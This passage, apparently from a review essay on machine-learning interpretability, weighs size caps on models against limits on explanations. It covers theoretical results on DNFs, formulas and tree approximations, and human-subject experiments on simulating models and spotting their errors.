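In *Interpretable DNFs*, Cooper, Bousdira and Carbonnel (2025) limit the size of the explanation instead of the size of the model. They call a classifier interpretable if every decision has both a sufficient reason and a contrastive reason of at most k conditions, where k is small. A contrastive reason is a set of inputs that someone could change to reverse the decision.

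A limit on the size of sufficient reasons also limits the number of changes needed to reverse a decision. Suppose a lender refuses Anna and approves Ben, and three facts about Ben are enough to guarantee his approval. If the same three facts were true of Anna, the lender would have to approve her too, so changing at most three facts about her would reverse the refusal.

The converse is false, because a compact program can fail any small limit on the size of explanations. Suppose a lender approves everyone who meets an even number of conditions. That rule takes one line to write, but changing any one condition reverses the decision, so a sufficient reason has to include all of them. The rule "approve anyone who meets most of these 101 conditions" also takes one line, and every sufficient reason for its decisions needs at least 51 conditions.

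Cooper and colleagues prove that, for classifiers with yes-or-no inputs, limiting each explanation to k conditions also limits the size of the model. However many inputs it has, the model can be written in disjunctive normal form (DNF) with at most k^k terms. A DNF is a list of terms joined by "or", and each term is a set of conditions joined by "and". For k = 3, the limit is 27 terms, and 54 explanations are enough to cover every approval and every refusal.

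A model can be much shorter when written as a rule for refusals than as a rule for approvals. Suppose a lender looks for nine warning signs in three groups of three, and refuses anyone who shows all the signs in at least one group. The rule for refusals has three terms, one for each group. To explain an approval, the lender has to name one absent sign from each group. There are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 ways to do that, so the rule for approvals needs 27 terms.

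A tree of depth 3 also satisfies the limit for k = 3, because no path has more than three tests. It has at most 8 leaves, so 8 explanations cover every decision. But a depth limit of 3 excludes many models that an explanation limit of 3 allows. A tree needs a depth of at least 9 to represent the rule about warning signs, and one that checks the three groups in turn has 39 tests. Someone tracing an approval might go through nine tests even though three absent signs are enough to explain it. Per-prediction size can therefore overstate how much a person needs to know.

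The same rule takes 9 conditions to write in disjunctive normal form (DNF) for refusals, 81 in DNF for approvals, and 39 tests as a decision tree. A size cap therefore means little unless it specifies the notation.

The maximum number of terms rises from 27 for k = 3 to 256 for k = 4 and 3,125 for k = 5. An auditor could read 27 rules, but probably not 3,125. A limit on explanations makes decisions easier to trace and contest, but it keeps the whole model readable only if the limit is very low.

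Cooper and colleagues also designed a type of DNF that always meets the limit, and compared it with trees of depth k on 11 datasets. Accuracy was similar overall but varied between datasets. On tic-tac-toe positions with k = 3, the tree was 72% accurate and the two versions of the DNF were 70% and 76% accurate. With k = 6, the tree reached 92%, while neither DNF reached 80%. The DNFs usually had fewer than half as many terms as the trees had leaves. This count favours the DNFs, because their terms describe only one outcome, while a tree's leaves cover both.

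### Formulas in which each variable appears once

For formulas, *Shape Arithmetic Expressions* proposes two construction rules instead of a length limit. The first lets a developer apply any curve to a single variable or to an expression that is already transparent. The second lets them add, subtract, multiply or divide two transparent expressions that share no variables.

These rules assume that people understand a formula by taking it apart. If x and y both lie between 0 and 1, a reader can tell from the two ranges that x − y lies between −1 and 1. When x lies between 0 and 1, so does x², but x − x² lies only between 0 and 0.25. The reader can't work that out from the separate ranges, because x and x² vary together.

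Under these rules, each variable appears at most once. The paper also excludes redundant steps, such as applying one curve directly to another, and proves that a formula with n variables then has at most 4n − 2 symbols. For three variables the maximum is 10, compared with 8 for a generalised additive model.

In a standard collection of 100 physics equations, 86 fit the rules, some of them only after rewriting. One example is the equation for the relativistic Doppler effect,

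ω = ω₀(1 + v/c) / √(1 − v²/c²),

in which v and c both appear twice. If the developer replaces everything except ω₀ with a single curve that depends on v/c, each variable appears once and the reader can look at the curve on a plot. The same method works for the beam equation, since λ₁F − λ₂F² is a single curve in F.

The paper tests the approach by predicting the final temperature of heated ice from its mass m, its starting temperature t₀ and the energy E. Ordinary symbolic regression, with up to 40 symbols, reached an R² of 0.867, where 1 is a perfect fit. A formula with two curves, s₁(E/m + s₂(t₀)), reached 0.999. The plot of s₁ is flat where the ice melts and where the water boils. The width of the first flat stretch gives an estimate of 78.85 calories per gram for the energy needed to melt ice, compared with a true value of 79.72.

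This is good evidence that fewer symbols and a better fit can go together when a reader can use plots, but it doesn't show how many symbols a person can follow. The maximum number of symbols increases with the number of inputs, so a formula with 200 variables could have 798 symbols and still count as transparent. The paper acknowledges that some curves may be hard to interpret and that many nested steps may take more mental effort to follow, so developers may need further limits.

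### Approximating a complicated classifier with a small tree

If a model is too complicated to read, a developer may try to imitate it with a small decision tree. Bressan, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2024), in *A Theory of Interpretable Approximations*, ask when this is possible. Their main example is a classifier that labels points inside a circle "yes" and points outside it "no". What a tree can do depends on its tests and on the data:

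- If the tests can only compare horizontal positions, the tree can't distinguish between two points on the same vertical line. Some errors may remain however deep it is.
- If the tests can use any straight line, a large enough tree can be as accurate as one likes. But no fixed depth is enough for all data, because the tree needs more and more cuts to follow the curve when the points lie very close to the circle.
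- If there is an empty gap around the circle, a polygon fits inside the gap and separates the two groups without error. A tree can test the sides of the polygon one by one, and its depth depends only on the width of the gap.

Bressan and colleagues prove that if the tests are simple in a technical sense (they have finite VC dimension, which limits the number of ways they can divide a set of points), every classifier falls into one of three cases. Either trees can't approximate it, or they can but no depth limit works, or one fixed depth is enough for any data and any accuracy, though the tree itself may still have to change with the data. This rules out intermediate cases, such as classifiers for which the tree has to grow slowly as the required accuracy increases. The same three-way split holds for other measures of size, such as the number of operations in a logical formula.

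A fixed depth can still be large. If the gap is 10% of the circle's radius, a polygon with 8 sides fits in the gap. A gap of 1% needs 23 sides, and a gap of 0.01% needs 223. All three count as interpretable under this definition, although a person would have trouble following a list of 223 tests. The theorem shows only that a suitable tree exists, and Bressan and colleagues don't address how to find it or how much data that would take.

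### Short explanations that leave nothing out

Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, reach a more negative conclusion about large systems such as chatbots and image generators. They prove that no system that performs well on a complex task can have an explanation that is both interpretable and completely faithful. A completely faithful explanation would let someone calculate the probability of every output as precisely as they liked.

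The proof doesn't need a full definition of interpretability. People can read and remember only a limited amount of text, so an interpretable explanation has to be short, even though a short explanation may still be incomprehensible. If no short explanation exists, no interpretable one does either. Leaving out some small terms, the result is

average prediction error + length of the explanation ≥ average complexity of the correct outputs.

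The prediction error is the logarithm of perplexity, a standard measure of how badly a language model predicts text. The complexity of an output is its Kolmogorov complexity given the input, which is the length of the shortest program that produces the output from that input. For example, if the average complexity is 10,000 bits and the average error is 2,000 bits, a complete explanation needs at least about 8,000 bits, or 1,000 characters at 8 bits each.

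A program can use a complete explanation of a system to reproduce the system's predictions. If the predictions are good, the program needs only a small correction to produce the right output. The explanation and the correction together therefore can't be much shorter than the shortest program for that output.

This inequality rules out almost nothing for a simple output, such as a single yes-or-no loan decision. A program can always contain the output and print it, so the complexity of an output can't be much greater than its length. The inequality matters for long outputs, or if one treats a very large number of decisions as a single output.

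People can also read far more than the size caps in earlier sections allow. Someone who read 250 words a minute, eight hours a day, for 50 years would read about 2.2 billion words. At that rate, reading a list of 10 billion weights once would take more than 200 years. Limits of this kind rule out reading a very large network, but they don't help in choosing between formulas of 15 and 70 symbols.

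Where the result applies, it affects both definitions of interpretability, because a compact model would itself be a short and complete explanation. Suzuki and Wang conclude that people should usually give up complete faithfulness and explain only the parts of a system's behaviour that matter for its use. They add that AI governance should assume explanations are always incomplete. However, it is difficult for an overseer to know in advance which parts of the behaviour matter.

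### What the user has to supply

In *The Standard Interpretable Model*, Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026) try to separate the formal properties of an interpretable model from the choices that depend on its user. They imagine a user with a fixed vocabulary of concepts and limited time or computing power, and they set three conditions.

Each concept must mean the same thing in the model as it does to the user. If the user thinks that one apple is rounder than another, the model's score for "round" must also be higher. The output must depend only on these concepts, so turning an apple upside down can't change the prediction if it leaves every concept unchanged. The model may also combine the concepts only in ways the user can reason about.

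Barbiero and colleagues express each condition as a symmetry, a property that stays the same under some change. One such symmetry identifies linear functions, because a linear function's value midway between two points is the average of its values at those points. For f(c) = c, the values at 2 and 4 average 3, which is f(3). The function f(c) = c² fails this test because its values at 2 and 4 average 10, but f(3) is 9.

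A developer who knows how the user scores each concept can measure how far a model departs from the conditions on meaning and dependence. For the condition on reasoning, the developer must first decide which functions the user can handle. Barbiero and colleagues say that no human can meaningfully process a rule with a thousand conditions, but they assume this about people rather than derive it from the theory. The averaging test wouldn't impose such a limit, since a linear model with a thousand concepts passes it just as well as one with three.

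They also report that language models built on these principles perform as well as equivalent opaque ones, and conclude that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability comes from poor model design. That conclusion depends on an accurate description of the user. If the developer assumes that people can reason about any linear function, a model can satisfy every condition and still be too large for anyone to follow.

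The other proofs depend on similar assumptions. Cooper and colleagues let the developer choose k, and the rules for transparent formulas assume that readers take a formula apart. A mathematical proof can establish that no decision needs an explanation of more than three conditions, but not that a nurse will have time to check them or will notice when one is wrong.

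## Experiments on how well people follow models of different sizes

Researchers have directly tested whether people can follow trees, rules, formulas and small neural networks by showing them a model and an input and asking what the model will output. People generally take longer with larger models and sometimes make more mistakes, but what they have to do at each step seems to matter at least as much as the number of steps.

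### Working out a prediction by hand

In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) recruited 1,000 people online. Each participant worked with a decision tree, a small neural network and a logistic regression, a linear model that converts its total into a number between 0 and 1 and answers "yes" if that number is at least 0.5. The researchers trained these models on four artificial datasets with two, two, three and five inputs. The data were simple enough for every model to classify perfectly, and the inputs had letters instead of names so that nobody could draw on knowledge of a subject. The researchers dropped a planned dataset with ten inputs because people took so long in a pilot test.

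Participants read the tree as a diagram. For the other two models, they filled in a worksheet that set out every multiplication and addition. In the simulation task, they worked out the output for one input. In the "what if" task, the researchers changed one value in that input and asked for the new output. Participants could look at their earlier worksheet but had no blanks for repeating the calculation. Half the correct answers were "yes", and the change altered the output in half the cases, so guessing would be right about 50% of the time.

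Slack and colleagues analysed the answers of the 930 people who passed a simple addition check and said that they had tried their best:

| Model | Simulation task correct | "What if" task correct | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 717 (77%) | 719 (77%) | 594 (64%) |
| Logistic regression | 592 (64%) | 579 (62%) | 425 (46%) |
| Neural network | 556 (60%) | 499 (54%) | 337 (36%) |

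People did clearly better with trees than with logistic regression or the network. The difference between those last two on the simulation task could be due to chance. On the "what if" task, people's answers about the network were not significantly better than guesses.

These scores are low for such small models. If everyone who couldn't work out an output tossed a coin, only about 54% of participants simulated the tree, 27% the logistic regression and 20% the network. No logistic regression had more than five inputs, so each would satisfy almost any cap on the number of terms. Yet most people apparently couldn't simulate one as Lipton's definition of simulatability requires, even with a worksheet that listed every step.

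The worksheet may have made the logistic regression look harder than it is. In the last step, participants had to put their total into a formula with a negative exponent. The formula gives at least 0.5 whenever the total is at least zero, so anyone who knew this could have stopped after the addition. Because the model is linear, participants could also take a shortcut in the "what if" task by multiplying the change by one weight and adjusting their earlier total. The score of 62% suggests that many people didn't notice this, or were adjusting a total that was already wrong.

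### The number of operations as a predictor

Slack and colleagues also tested a proxy for difficulty, the number of operations a computer carries out to produce one output. They illustrate it with a tree with two inputs, a and b. When a is −80 and b is 200, the path to the answer passes through 5 tests and takes 17 operations. When a is −64 and b is 115, the path passes through 10 tests and takes 32 operations.

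At each test, the computer reads a value, checks whether it has reached a leaf and makes a comparison. It performs two more operations at the leaf, so a path with d tests takes 3d + 2 operations. Both predictions use the same tree, so whole-model size can't explain why one takes more work than the other, but per-prediction size can.

People took longer when the count was higher, most clearly on the simulation task. They also made more mistakes with trees when the count was higher. Slack and colleagues found no clear relation between the count and mistakes for logistic regressions or networks, perhaps because these models covered a narrower range of counts, or because some participants hadn't understood the task.

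Counting operations is also a doubtful way to compare different types of model, because it gives a comparison the same weight as a multiplication. A person can see at a glance that −80 is less than 50 but will probably need a calculator to multiply −85 by −2.42. Participants consistently failed with the largest networks, which needed more than 100 operations. A tree would need a path of 33 tests to reach that number, and the study didn't show participants any such tree. Slack and colleagues therefore can't tell whether people failed because of the networks' size or because they were networks. This leaves open Lipton's claim that a compact network may be more transparent than a deep tree.

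Some participants in the study by Slack and colleagues spent more than 30 minutes simulating a network. The network in the study's printed example fits on one page and needs only 18 multiplications to produce an output. Slack and colleagues suspect that people kept going because they feared losing their payment, and conclude that nobody could simulate such a network when time is short. On that evidence, even a model that easily fits on a page may take longer than a "reasonable time" to simulate.

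The researchers describe their tasks as a minimum requirement. A model that people can't simulate shouldn't count as interpretable in this sense, but one that they can simulate may still be inadequate in other ways. The researchers' example is a defence lawyer whose client has received a risk score from a computer. The lawyer may want to check that the score is correct (the simulation task) and to argue about how far it would change if a fact about the client were different (the "what if" task).

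### Longer sets of rules

A person using a list of rules first has to find the rule that applies, and an operation count for a single path doesn't include that search. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* reports six online studies of rule sets, with 150 people recruited for each. The rules explained which meals or medicines a computer would recommend to aliens. The researchers chose aliens so that participants couldn't rely on what they already knew about food or illness. Participants chose a recommendation themselves, checked one the computer had made, or said whether a change in the alien's circumstances would affect whether a recommendation was right.

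The researchers wrote the rules by hand to vary one feature at a time. Each extra line added about one second to the time a correct answer took, or eight to nine seconds in going from 2 lines to 10. After a strict correction for the number of tests, this effect was significant in only one of the two settings. According to the paper's text, that setting was the meals, but the figures in its table suggest it was the medicines. Repeating the same condition in several rules made little difference.

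New concepts slowed people down much more. For instance, a rule set might define "restless" as "grumpy or nodding" and then use the new word in later rules. Each new concept added about six seconds. People were about 8 to 13 seconds faster when the rules spelled out the full condition each time, although the researchers had expected named concepts to help. They suggest that one long line may be easier to read than a shorter one that requires looking up a definition elsewhere.

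This is awkward for the compact-form definition, because definitions are one of the main ways to shorten a program or formula. A program that defines a function once and calls it five times is shorter than one that repeats the code, but the reader has to go back to the definition. Familiar concepts may be an exception. The paper cites an experiment by Schmid and colleagues (2016) in which people sometimes worked out a program's output faster when they could recognise its intermediate concepts. The word "fever" in a medical rule probably saves a doctor time, unlike an invented word for an alien's mood.

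None of these variations had a significant effect on accuracy, but people may still follow long rule sets less reliably than short ones. The researchers had told participants to put accuracy first and speed second, and they believe that any added difficulty therefore showed up as extra time. Accuracy was much lower when they set a time limit in pilot tests. They also analysed only 367 of the 900 people they recruited, excluding the others mainly because they had failed the practice questions. The result therefore describes people who could already use rule sets and were free to take their time, which is closer to an auditor's position than to a nurse's.

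Questions about a change in circumstances were the hardest. People got more of them wrong than questions that asked them to choose a recommendation, and in most of the studies they also took significantly longer to answer them. The researchers think participants first worked out the original answer and then the new one. In the study by Slack and colleagues, the "what if" task took less time than the simulation task, but participants had just finished the original calculation. A person who wants to contest a decision usually hasn't done that calculation, so the alien studies are probably the better guide to how much work contesting a decision takes.

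Other experiments, several of them reviewed in *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim, 2019), have found that a model's size affects the accuracy of people's answers as well as their speed. In one of these, Huysmans and colleagues (2011) tested decision tables, trees and rules, and found that people who used larger models gave fewer correct answers, took longer and felt less confident. They proposed that a model stops being useful in practice beyond some level of complexity, which is close to defining interpretability by a size limit, with experimental support. But the relation between size and performance was weaker in parts of their study, and it isn't clear whether the participants knew anything about the subject of the data.

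Huysmans and colleagues also found that people were more accurate with tables than with the other forms. A table lists combinations of conditions with the output for each. It can take up more room than a tree that gives the same answers, so layout can matter as well as length. Piltaver and colleagues (2016) tested only decision trees and measured how long people took to classify a case, explain or validate a classification, and discover patterns. They found a clear relation between the complexity of a tree and how well people could use it. An experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues on models of house prices supports this finding.

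### Limits on working memory

Researchers who want a fixed size cap often appeal to psychology. In 1956, George Miller argued that people can hold about seven items in working memory. Rudin's 7±2 is the same figure. Some writers prefer the psychologist Nelson Cowan's lower limit of about four.

These limits apply to what people can keep in mind, but participants in these experiments had the model in front of them. In the alien studies, people used sets of ten rules with no significant loss of accuracy. In the study by Slack and colleagues, many participants failed with logistic regressions that had five inputs or fewer. A cap of seven would therefore have excluded the rule sets and allowed the regressions. A cap of four would have done no better, since three of the four datasets in the study by Slack and colleagues had two or three inputs.

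What counts as one item also depends on the reader. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* gives the example of the letters CIAFBINSA, which are difficult to remember until the reader sees them as three items (CIA, FBI and NSA) instead of nine. Similarly, an engineer may see the beam equation λ₁F − λ₂F² as a single familiar pattern, while someone else sees seven or eight separate symbols. A limit on items therefore can't be converted into a limit on symbols or tests without knowing the reader.

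Memory limits give some support to the stricter version of Lipton's definition. If contemplating the entire model at once means holding all of it in mind without looking at the page, then very few models qualify, and the threshold is probably below ten familiar items. But none of the four oversight tasks requires this, since an auditor tracing a decision, for example, can refer to the written model.

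### A score for formulas

Most people find sin(x) harder to work with than x + 1, though the two are almost the same length. Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues (2020), in *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas*, tried to measure such differences with an online survey. They generated 1,000 formulas at random and gave each of 334 respondents eight multiple-choice questions. Four questions were about simulatability and asked people to pick the closest estimate of a formula's output or the graph that matched the formula. The other four asked how a formula behaves as one variable varies over a range, for example whether it is always defined or ever becomes negative. The researchers classed these as questions about decomposability, although they also test whether people can predict a model's behaviour over many inputs.

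Participants rated their confidence in each answer. The researchers grouped formulas that had the same structural features and multiplied the share of correct answers in each group by the average confidence, which gave a score between 0 and 100%. They then fitted an equation to the scores of 73 groups:

score = 79.1 − 0.2ℓ − 0.5n − 3.4m − 4.5c

Here ℓ is the length of the formula, counting every variable, constant and operation, and n is the number of operations. m is the number of operations outside ordinary arithmetic, such as sines and square roots, and c measures how deeply these are nested. A later paper, *Model Learning with Personalized Interpretability Estimation (ML-PIE)* (Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues, 2021), describes c as the length of the longest unbroken chain of such operations.

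Take the formula x₁x₂ − 2x₃. It has seven symbols and three operations, all of them arithmetic, so its score is

79.1 − 0.2 × 7 − 0.5 × 3 = 76.2.

The formula sin(cos(√(x₁ + x₂))) is one symbol shorter. But it has four operations, three of which are outside arithmetic and form a chain of three, so its score is

79.1 − 0.2 × 6 − 0.5 × 4 − 3.4 × 3 − 4.5 × 3 = 52.2.

(If one counts the two links in the chain instead of its three operations, the score is 56.7.)

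A size cap would therefore accept the nested formula before the simpler one. With arithmetic alone, each extra symbol lowers the score by about 0.45 on average, since roughly every second symbol is an operation. An arithmetic formula would need about 60 symbols to score as low as the nested formula with six. But the survey's formulas had at most 31 symbols, so this comparison goes well beyond the data and doesn't show that people can follow 60 symbols of arithmetic.

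The equation also explains only about half of the variation in the scores, and its average error is about 26%. Long formulas usually contain more operations, so the data can't cleanly separate the effect of length from that of the operations. The score also combines performance with opinion, so a group of formulas that everyone got right would still score badly if people had doubted their answers. Many participants were probably comfortable with mathematics, since the researchers recruited them through university departments, social media and a Reddit forum for people who enjoy the subject.

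Virgolin and colleagues used the equation instead of length as the penalty in symbolic regression. The resulting formulas were often slightly longer than those from a search that penalised length, but had fewer nested functions. The researchers thought they were easier to interpret, or at least no harder, but didn't test this on readers.

For the later paper, Virgolin and colleagues asked 61 engineering students to guide the search. As the program ran, it showed each student two formulas at a time, and the student clicked on the one they found more interpretable. A neural network learned from these choices and steered the search towards formulas that the student was likely to prefer. The researchers then compared how the networks trained by different students would rank about 9,000 formulas. On a scale where 0 means the same order and 1 means no relation, the average distance was 0.13 between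 two students' rankings and 0.25 between a student's ranking and a ranking by number of symbols. Students therefore agreed with each other more than with the symbol count, though some pairs of students disagreed strongly.

At the end, the students compared formulas from their own search with equally accurate ones from a search that penalised length, without knowing which was which. They had no clear preference among simple formulas. Among more complex formulas for predicting house prices, they preferred the ones from their own search by about 20 percentage points. For credit decisions, they slightly preferred the ones from the search that penalised length. Even the most complex credit formulas were mostly sums and differences, and the researchers conclude that length is a good enough measure in such cases.

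### When people prefer longer models

The students only had to say which formula they found more interpretable, and didn't have to use either. Asking people which model is easier to understand can give a very different result from testing how well they use it. Allahyari and Lavesson (2011), whose work Fürnkranz and colleagues review, asked 100 students to compare pairs of trees and rule sets. These students rated larger models as more understandable on a dataset about labour, which the researchers expected them to know about, but preferred smaller models on one about contact lenses, which they were unlikely to know much about. Allahyari and Lavesson suggest that the extra steps and attributes in the larger labour models may have helped people understand the decision.

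Kononenko (1993) found a similar preference among medical experts. They rejected the rules from a decision-tree program because they were too short, and preferred the explanations from a naive Bayes classifier, a statistical model that gives every attribute a weight. These explanations listed the attributes that supported a conclusion separately from those that counted against it.

Fürnkranz and colleagues explain the conflict by separating three things people may mean by interpretability. A model is more comprehensible than another if people make fewer mistakes when they apply it to new cases. It is more justifiable if it conflicts less with what they already know, and more plausible if they are more likely to accept it. For example, anyone can correctly apply a model that predicts the temperature will rise on odd-numbered days and fall on even-numbered ones, but nobody would believe it.

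The experiments in which smaller models did better mostly measured comprehensibility. Kononenko's doctors instead judged whether a rule was a good enough explanation by comparing it with their own experience. A short rule can be accurate and still seem inadequate. For example, the rule "an animal with a trunk is an elephant" identifies elephants accurately, but a description that also mentions size, tusks and large ears gives a much better idea of what an elephant is.

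This distinction doesn't explain every result. People in the alien studies gave ratings as well as answers, and they rated longer rule sets as harder to use. But they had just used the rules, knew nothing about the setting, and were paid in a way that rewarded speed. Allahyari and Lavesson's students also preferred smaller models when they didn't know the subject. People seem most likely to prefer longer models when they know something about the subject and don't have to apply the model themselves.

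Fürnkranz and colleagues then ran their own experiments on plausibility, in which they showed online workers pairs of rules about traffic accidents, quality of life in cities, films and mushrooms. The rules in each pair covered similar numbers of cases but usually differed in length. In one pair, the longer rule identified edible mushrooms by four conditions, on the gills, stalk, ring and spores, and the shorter rule by a smell of anise. Across 1,002 judgements, people showed no preference for shorter rules on any of the four subjects. They tended to find longer rules more plausible for cities and, more strongly, for mushrooms, where the correlation between length and plausibility was 0.37.

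Part of this preference came from people misunderstanding "and". In logic, each condition added with "and" can only reduce the number of cases a rule covers, but people sometimes read it as adding cases, as in "she invited friends and colleagues". The researchers repeated the experiment with extra screening questions on this point, and the share of people who failed the screening rose from 11% to 31% for cities and from 13% to 44% for mushrooms. Among those who passed, the preference for longer rules disappeared for cities and fell to 0.28 for mushrooms. These rules would count as readable under either definition of interpretability, yet a large minority of the workers failed questions about what "and" means in them.

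In another experiment, the researchers told people how often each film rule had been right and how many films it covered. One rule was right for 518 of 995 films, or 52%, and another for 29 of 55, or 53%. The second percentage is much less reliable because it comes from far fewer films. A higher percentage made people more likely to accept a rule, but the number of films had no detectable effect.

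An expert's complaint that a model is too short matters for oversight, because the model may leave out something important. A strict size cap could remove the conditions a doctor needs to judge whether a rule makes sense. But an expert's approval is weak evidence that the expert can trace or predict the model's decisions. Developers who choose a model by asking people which one they like may end up with one that is convincing but hard to check.

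A compact description can be harder to follow than a longer one. Fürnkranz and colleagues repeat an example from Munroe (2013), who imagined telling a driver to take every left turn except those onto a prime-numbered highway or a street named after a president. This may be the shortest way to describe the route, but a driver would much rather have a longer list of turns.

### Crowd workers and artificial data

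Most participants in the larger experiments were crowd workers, who do small tasks online for pay. According to research that Fürnkranz and colleagues cite, such workers are younger and more educated than the general population. They are about as good with numbers as undergraduates, but learn more slowly than university students and may struggle with complex tasks. The workers in the study by Slack and colleagues received $3.50 for work that the researchers expected to take 20 to 30 minutes. A trained auditor with a week to work would probably do better with a logistic regression than they did. Their scores are therefore better evidence of what the public can do with an unfamiliar model than of what a professional can do.

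The artificial data could distort the results in either direction. Inputs called a and b make a model harder to remember and give the reader no way to notice an absurd result. But with meaningful inputs, a person who knows the subject may skip steps and give the answer that seems sensible instead of the one the model would produce. The researchers used meaningless inputs to avoid this. This removed most of what Lipton calls decomposability, so their experiments can't show how much meaningful inputs help.

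The study by Slack and colleagues also changed the presentation along with the type of model. The tree was a diagram and the other two models were worksheets, so some of the tree's advantage may come from the diagram. The researchers say their results hold for these particular displays, datasets and inputs.

The models were also small. The longest rule set about aliens had ten rules, and the formulas in the survey had at most 31 symbols. Slack and colleagues' example tree had one path of ten tests, but their participants could follow the path for a given input without understanding the rest of the tree. No participant in these studies had to understand a model as large as a tree with a thousand tests, where the two definitions give different answers.

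## Experiments on whether people catch a model's mistakes

A person who can work out a model's output may still not notice that the output is wrong. The experiments on following a model by hand can't show whether people notice mistakes. Slack and colleagues, for example, used models that classified their artificial data perfectly, so participants had no mistakes to catch. To find out whether understanding a model helps people oversee it, researchers have to give them a model that is sometimes wrong and see what they do.

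### Estimating apartment prices

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments with 3,800 online workers. Participants estimated the selling prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side with help from a linear model. They always saw eight facts about each apartment, including its floor area, its maintenance fee, and the numbers of bedrooms and bathrooms.

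The researchers varied only how they presented the model. Some people had a model that used all eight facts, and others had one that used only floor area and number of bathrooms. Within each group, some saw the model's coefficients and others saw only its predictions. The two models gave the same rounded prediction for almost every apartment, so differences in behaviour had to come from the presentation. Both models would pass almost any size cap. The smaller one adds $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot to a constant.

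In the first experiment, 1,250 people used one of the four versions or had no model. They practised on ten apartments and then saw twelve new ones. For each new apartment, people with a model guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then estimated the price themselves.

People who saw the coefficients of the two-input model guessed its predictions more accurately than the other groups. But people who saw all eight coefficients of the larger model did worst, even worse than those who saw none. The researchers had not planned this comparison, but they found the same pattern in their second experiment. Eight terms is within the range of 7±2 that Rudin cites, so a model within that range can still be too large for people to use when they have many cases to get through.

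Seeing how the model worked did not help people rely on it when they should have. On the ten ordinary apartments, participants' own estimates were less accurate on average than the model's, so they would have done better to copy it. But people who could see the two-input model departed from its predictions about as much as people who used the hidden eight-input model. The first group reported slightly more confidence in their model, by 0.25 points on a five-point scale, but this difference was not significant in the second experiment.

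The last two apartments tested whether people would notice a large error. Both had one bedroom, but one had two bathrooms and the other, which the researchers invented, had three. The smaller model prices the invented apartment $700,000 above an otherwise identical one with one bathroom, because the amount it adds for extra bathrooms doesn't depend on the number of bedrooms.

People who saw the coefficients stayed closer to the inflated prediction for the three-bathroom apartment than people who didn't see them. For the two-bathroom apartment, the two groups did not differ significantly in how far they moved from the model's prediction, but those who saw the coefficients made larger errors in estimating its real price. People without a model made smaller errors on this apartment than people with one.

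New York prices might have confused people from elsewhere, so the researchers repeated the experiment with 750 new participants and prices divided by ten. The main results were the same. In both experiments, the people who were best at predicting the model's output were no better at spotting its mistakes, and seeing the coefficients made people more likely to accept an absurd price.

### Why visible workings did not help

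In the third experiment, 1,000 people estimated the prices of all twelve apartments before they learned that they would have a model. They then saw its predictions and could revise their estimates. The researchers measured how far each person moved towards the model:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|

Someone who starts at $800,000, sees a prediction of $1.2 million and settles on $1 million has moved halfway, which gives a weight of 0.5. The average weight did not differ significantly between the visible two-input model and the hidden eight-input one. Labelling the hidden model "Human Expert" also made no significant difference. But this time, people who saw the coefficients were no worse than others at correcting the inflated predictions.

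Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest two reasons for the change. One is information overload, in which the coefficients distract people from odd features of the apartment. The other is anchoring, the tendency of an earlier number to pull later estimates towards it. In the first two experiments, people gave their final estimate while looking at their own guess of the model's prediction. For those who could simulate the model well, that guess was too high. Those who couldn't see the model's workings seem to have assumed that it would allow for the strange layout, so their guesses were lower and more sensible. In the third experiment, everyone saw their own first estimate instead.

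In a pilot study for the third experiment, people estimated each price just before they saw the model's prediction. Those with the visible two-input model gave estimates that were already closer to its predictions. The researchers suspect that these people had learned the model's price per bathroom and per square foot and were applying it themselves. They describe this as a possible benefit of simple models, but an overseer who has adopted a model's pricing rule will probably make the same mistakes as the model.

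The fourth experiment tested a remedy on 800 people, who all used the two-input model. The researchers stopped asking people to guess the model's prediction, to remove that anchor. They used the earlier three-bathroom apartment of 726 square feet and an even stranger one, with one bedroom and three bathrooms in 350 square feet. Half the participants saw a warning that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual and that they should take it into account.

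Without the warning, people who saw the coefficients stayed closer to the inflated predictions, as before. People who got the warning moved further from those predictions, and seeing the coefficients no longer made a significant difference.

The problem persisted without the guessing step, so anchoring on one's own guess can't fully explain it. Distraction fits the results better, although "overload" is a strong word for a display of two coefficients and a constant. The researchers infer this explanation from the effect of the warning, not from any record of what people looked at.

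The warning also works only if somebody knows that a case is unusual. The researchers suggest training a second model to flag such cases, asking professionals for their own estimate first, and hiding a model's workings until a user asks for them. The third experiment gives some support for asking for an estimate first, but it also differed from the earlier experiments in other ways. Flagging unusual cases won't help when a model is wrong about ordinary ones.

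Readable coefficients can still help people find faults. The researchers used them to design the test, because they could see that the model would overvalue extra bathrooms. They note that this would have been harder with a black box. But they were studying the model to find where it would fail. The participants were lay people paid a flat fee to price one apartment after another, and nobody had asked them to look for weaknesses in the model.

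### Data scientists and planted faults

Kaur, Nori and colleagues, in *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company work with a model that used 1994 US census data to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. Six participants had a generalised additive model, which gives each input its own curve. The other five had a large set of decision trees and SHAP, a tool that divides the credit for each prediction among the inputs.

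The researchers had prepared six common problems for participants to find. For example, they changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, the average age in the data, as a careless analyst might do to fill in missing values. The model's predictions then jumped at age 38. The researchers asked each participant directly about the relationship between age and income, and counted any sign of confusion or suspicion as a success. Only four of the 11 succeeded. One additive-model user said of the jump, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

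Ten participants questioned whether a model based on 1994 data would work today, but only one noticed that "Federal Employee", "Federal Worker" and "Federal Govt" were the same category. On average, participants found 2.5 of the six problems, yet they rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

These counts combine people who used the additive model with people who used SHAP, and no group worked without charts. So they show that experts can miss faults visible on a plot, but not whether the additive model helped.

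Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine-learning experience and compared the two tools. About half saw normal charts. The rest saw charts on which the researchers had rearranged the input names so that the least important input appeared to be the most important. People with the additive model read the charts more accurately and found the work less demanding. When the names were wrong, they were also less confident than SHAP users that the model was reasonable.

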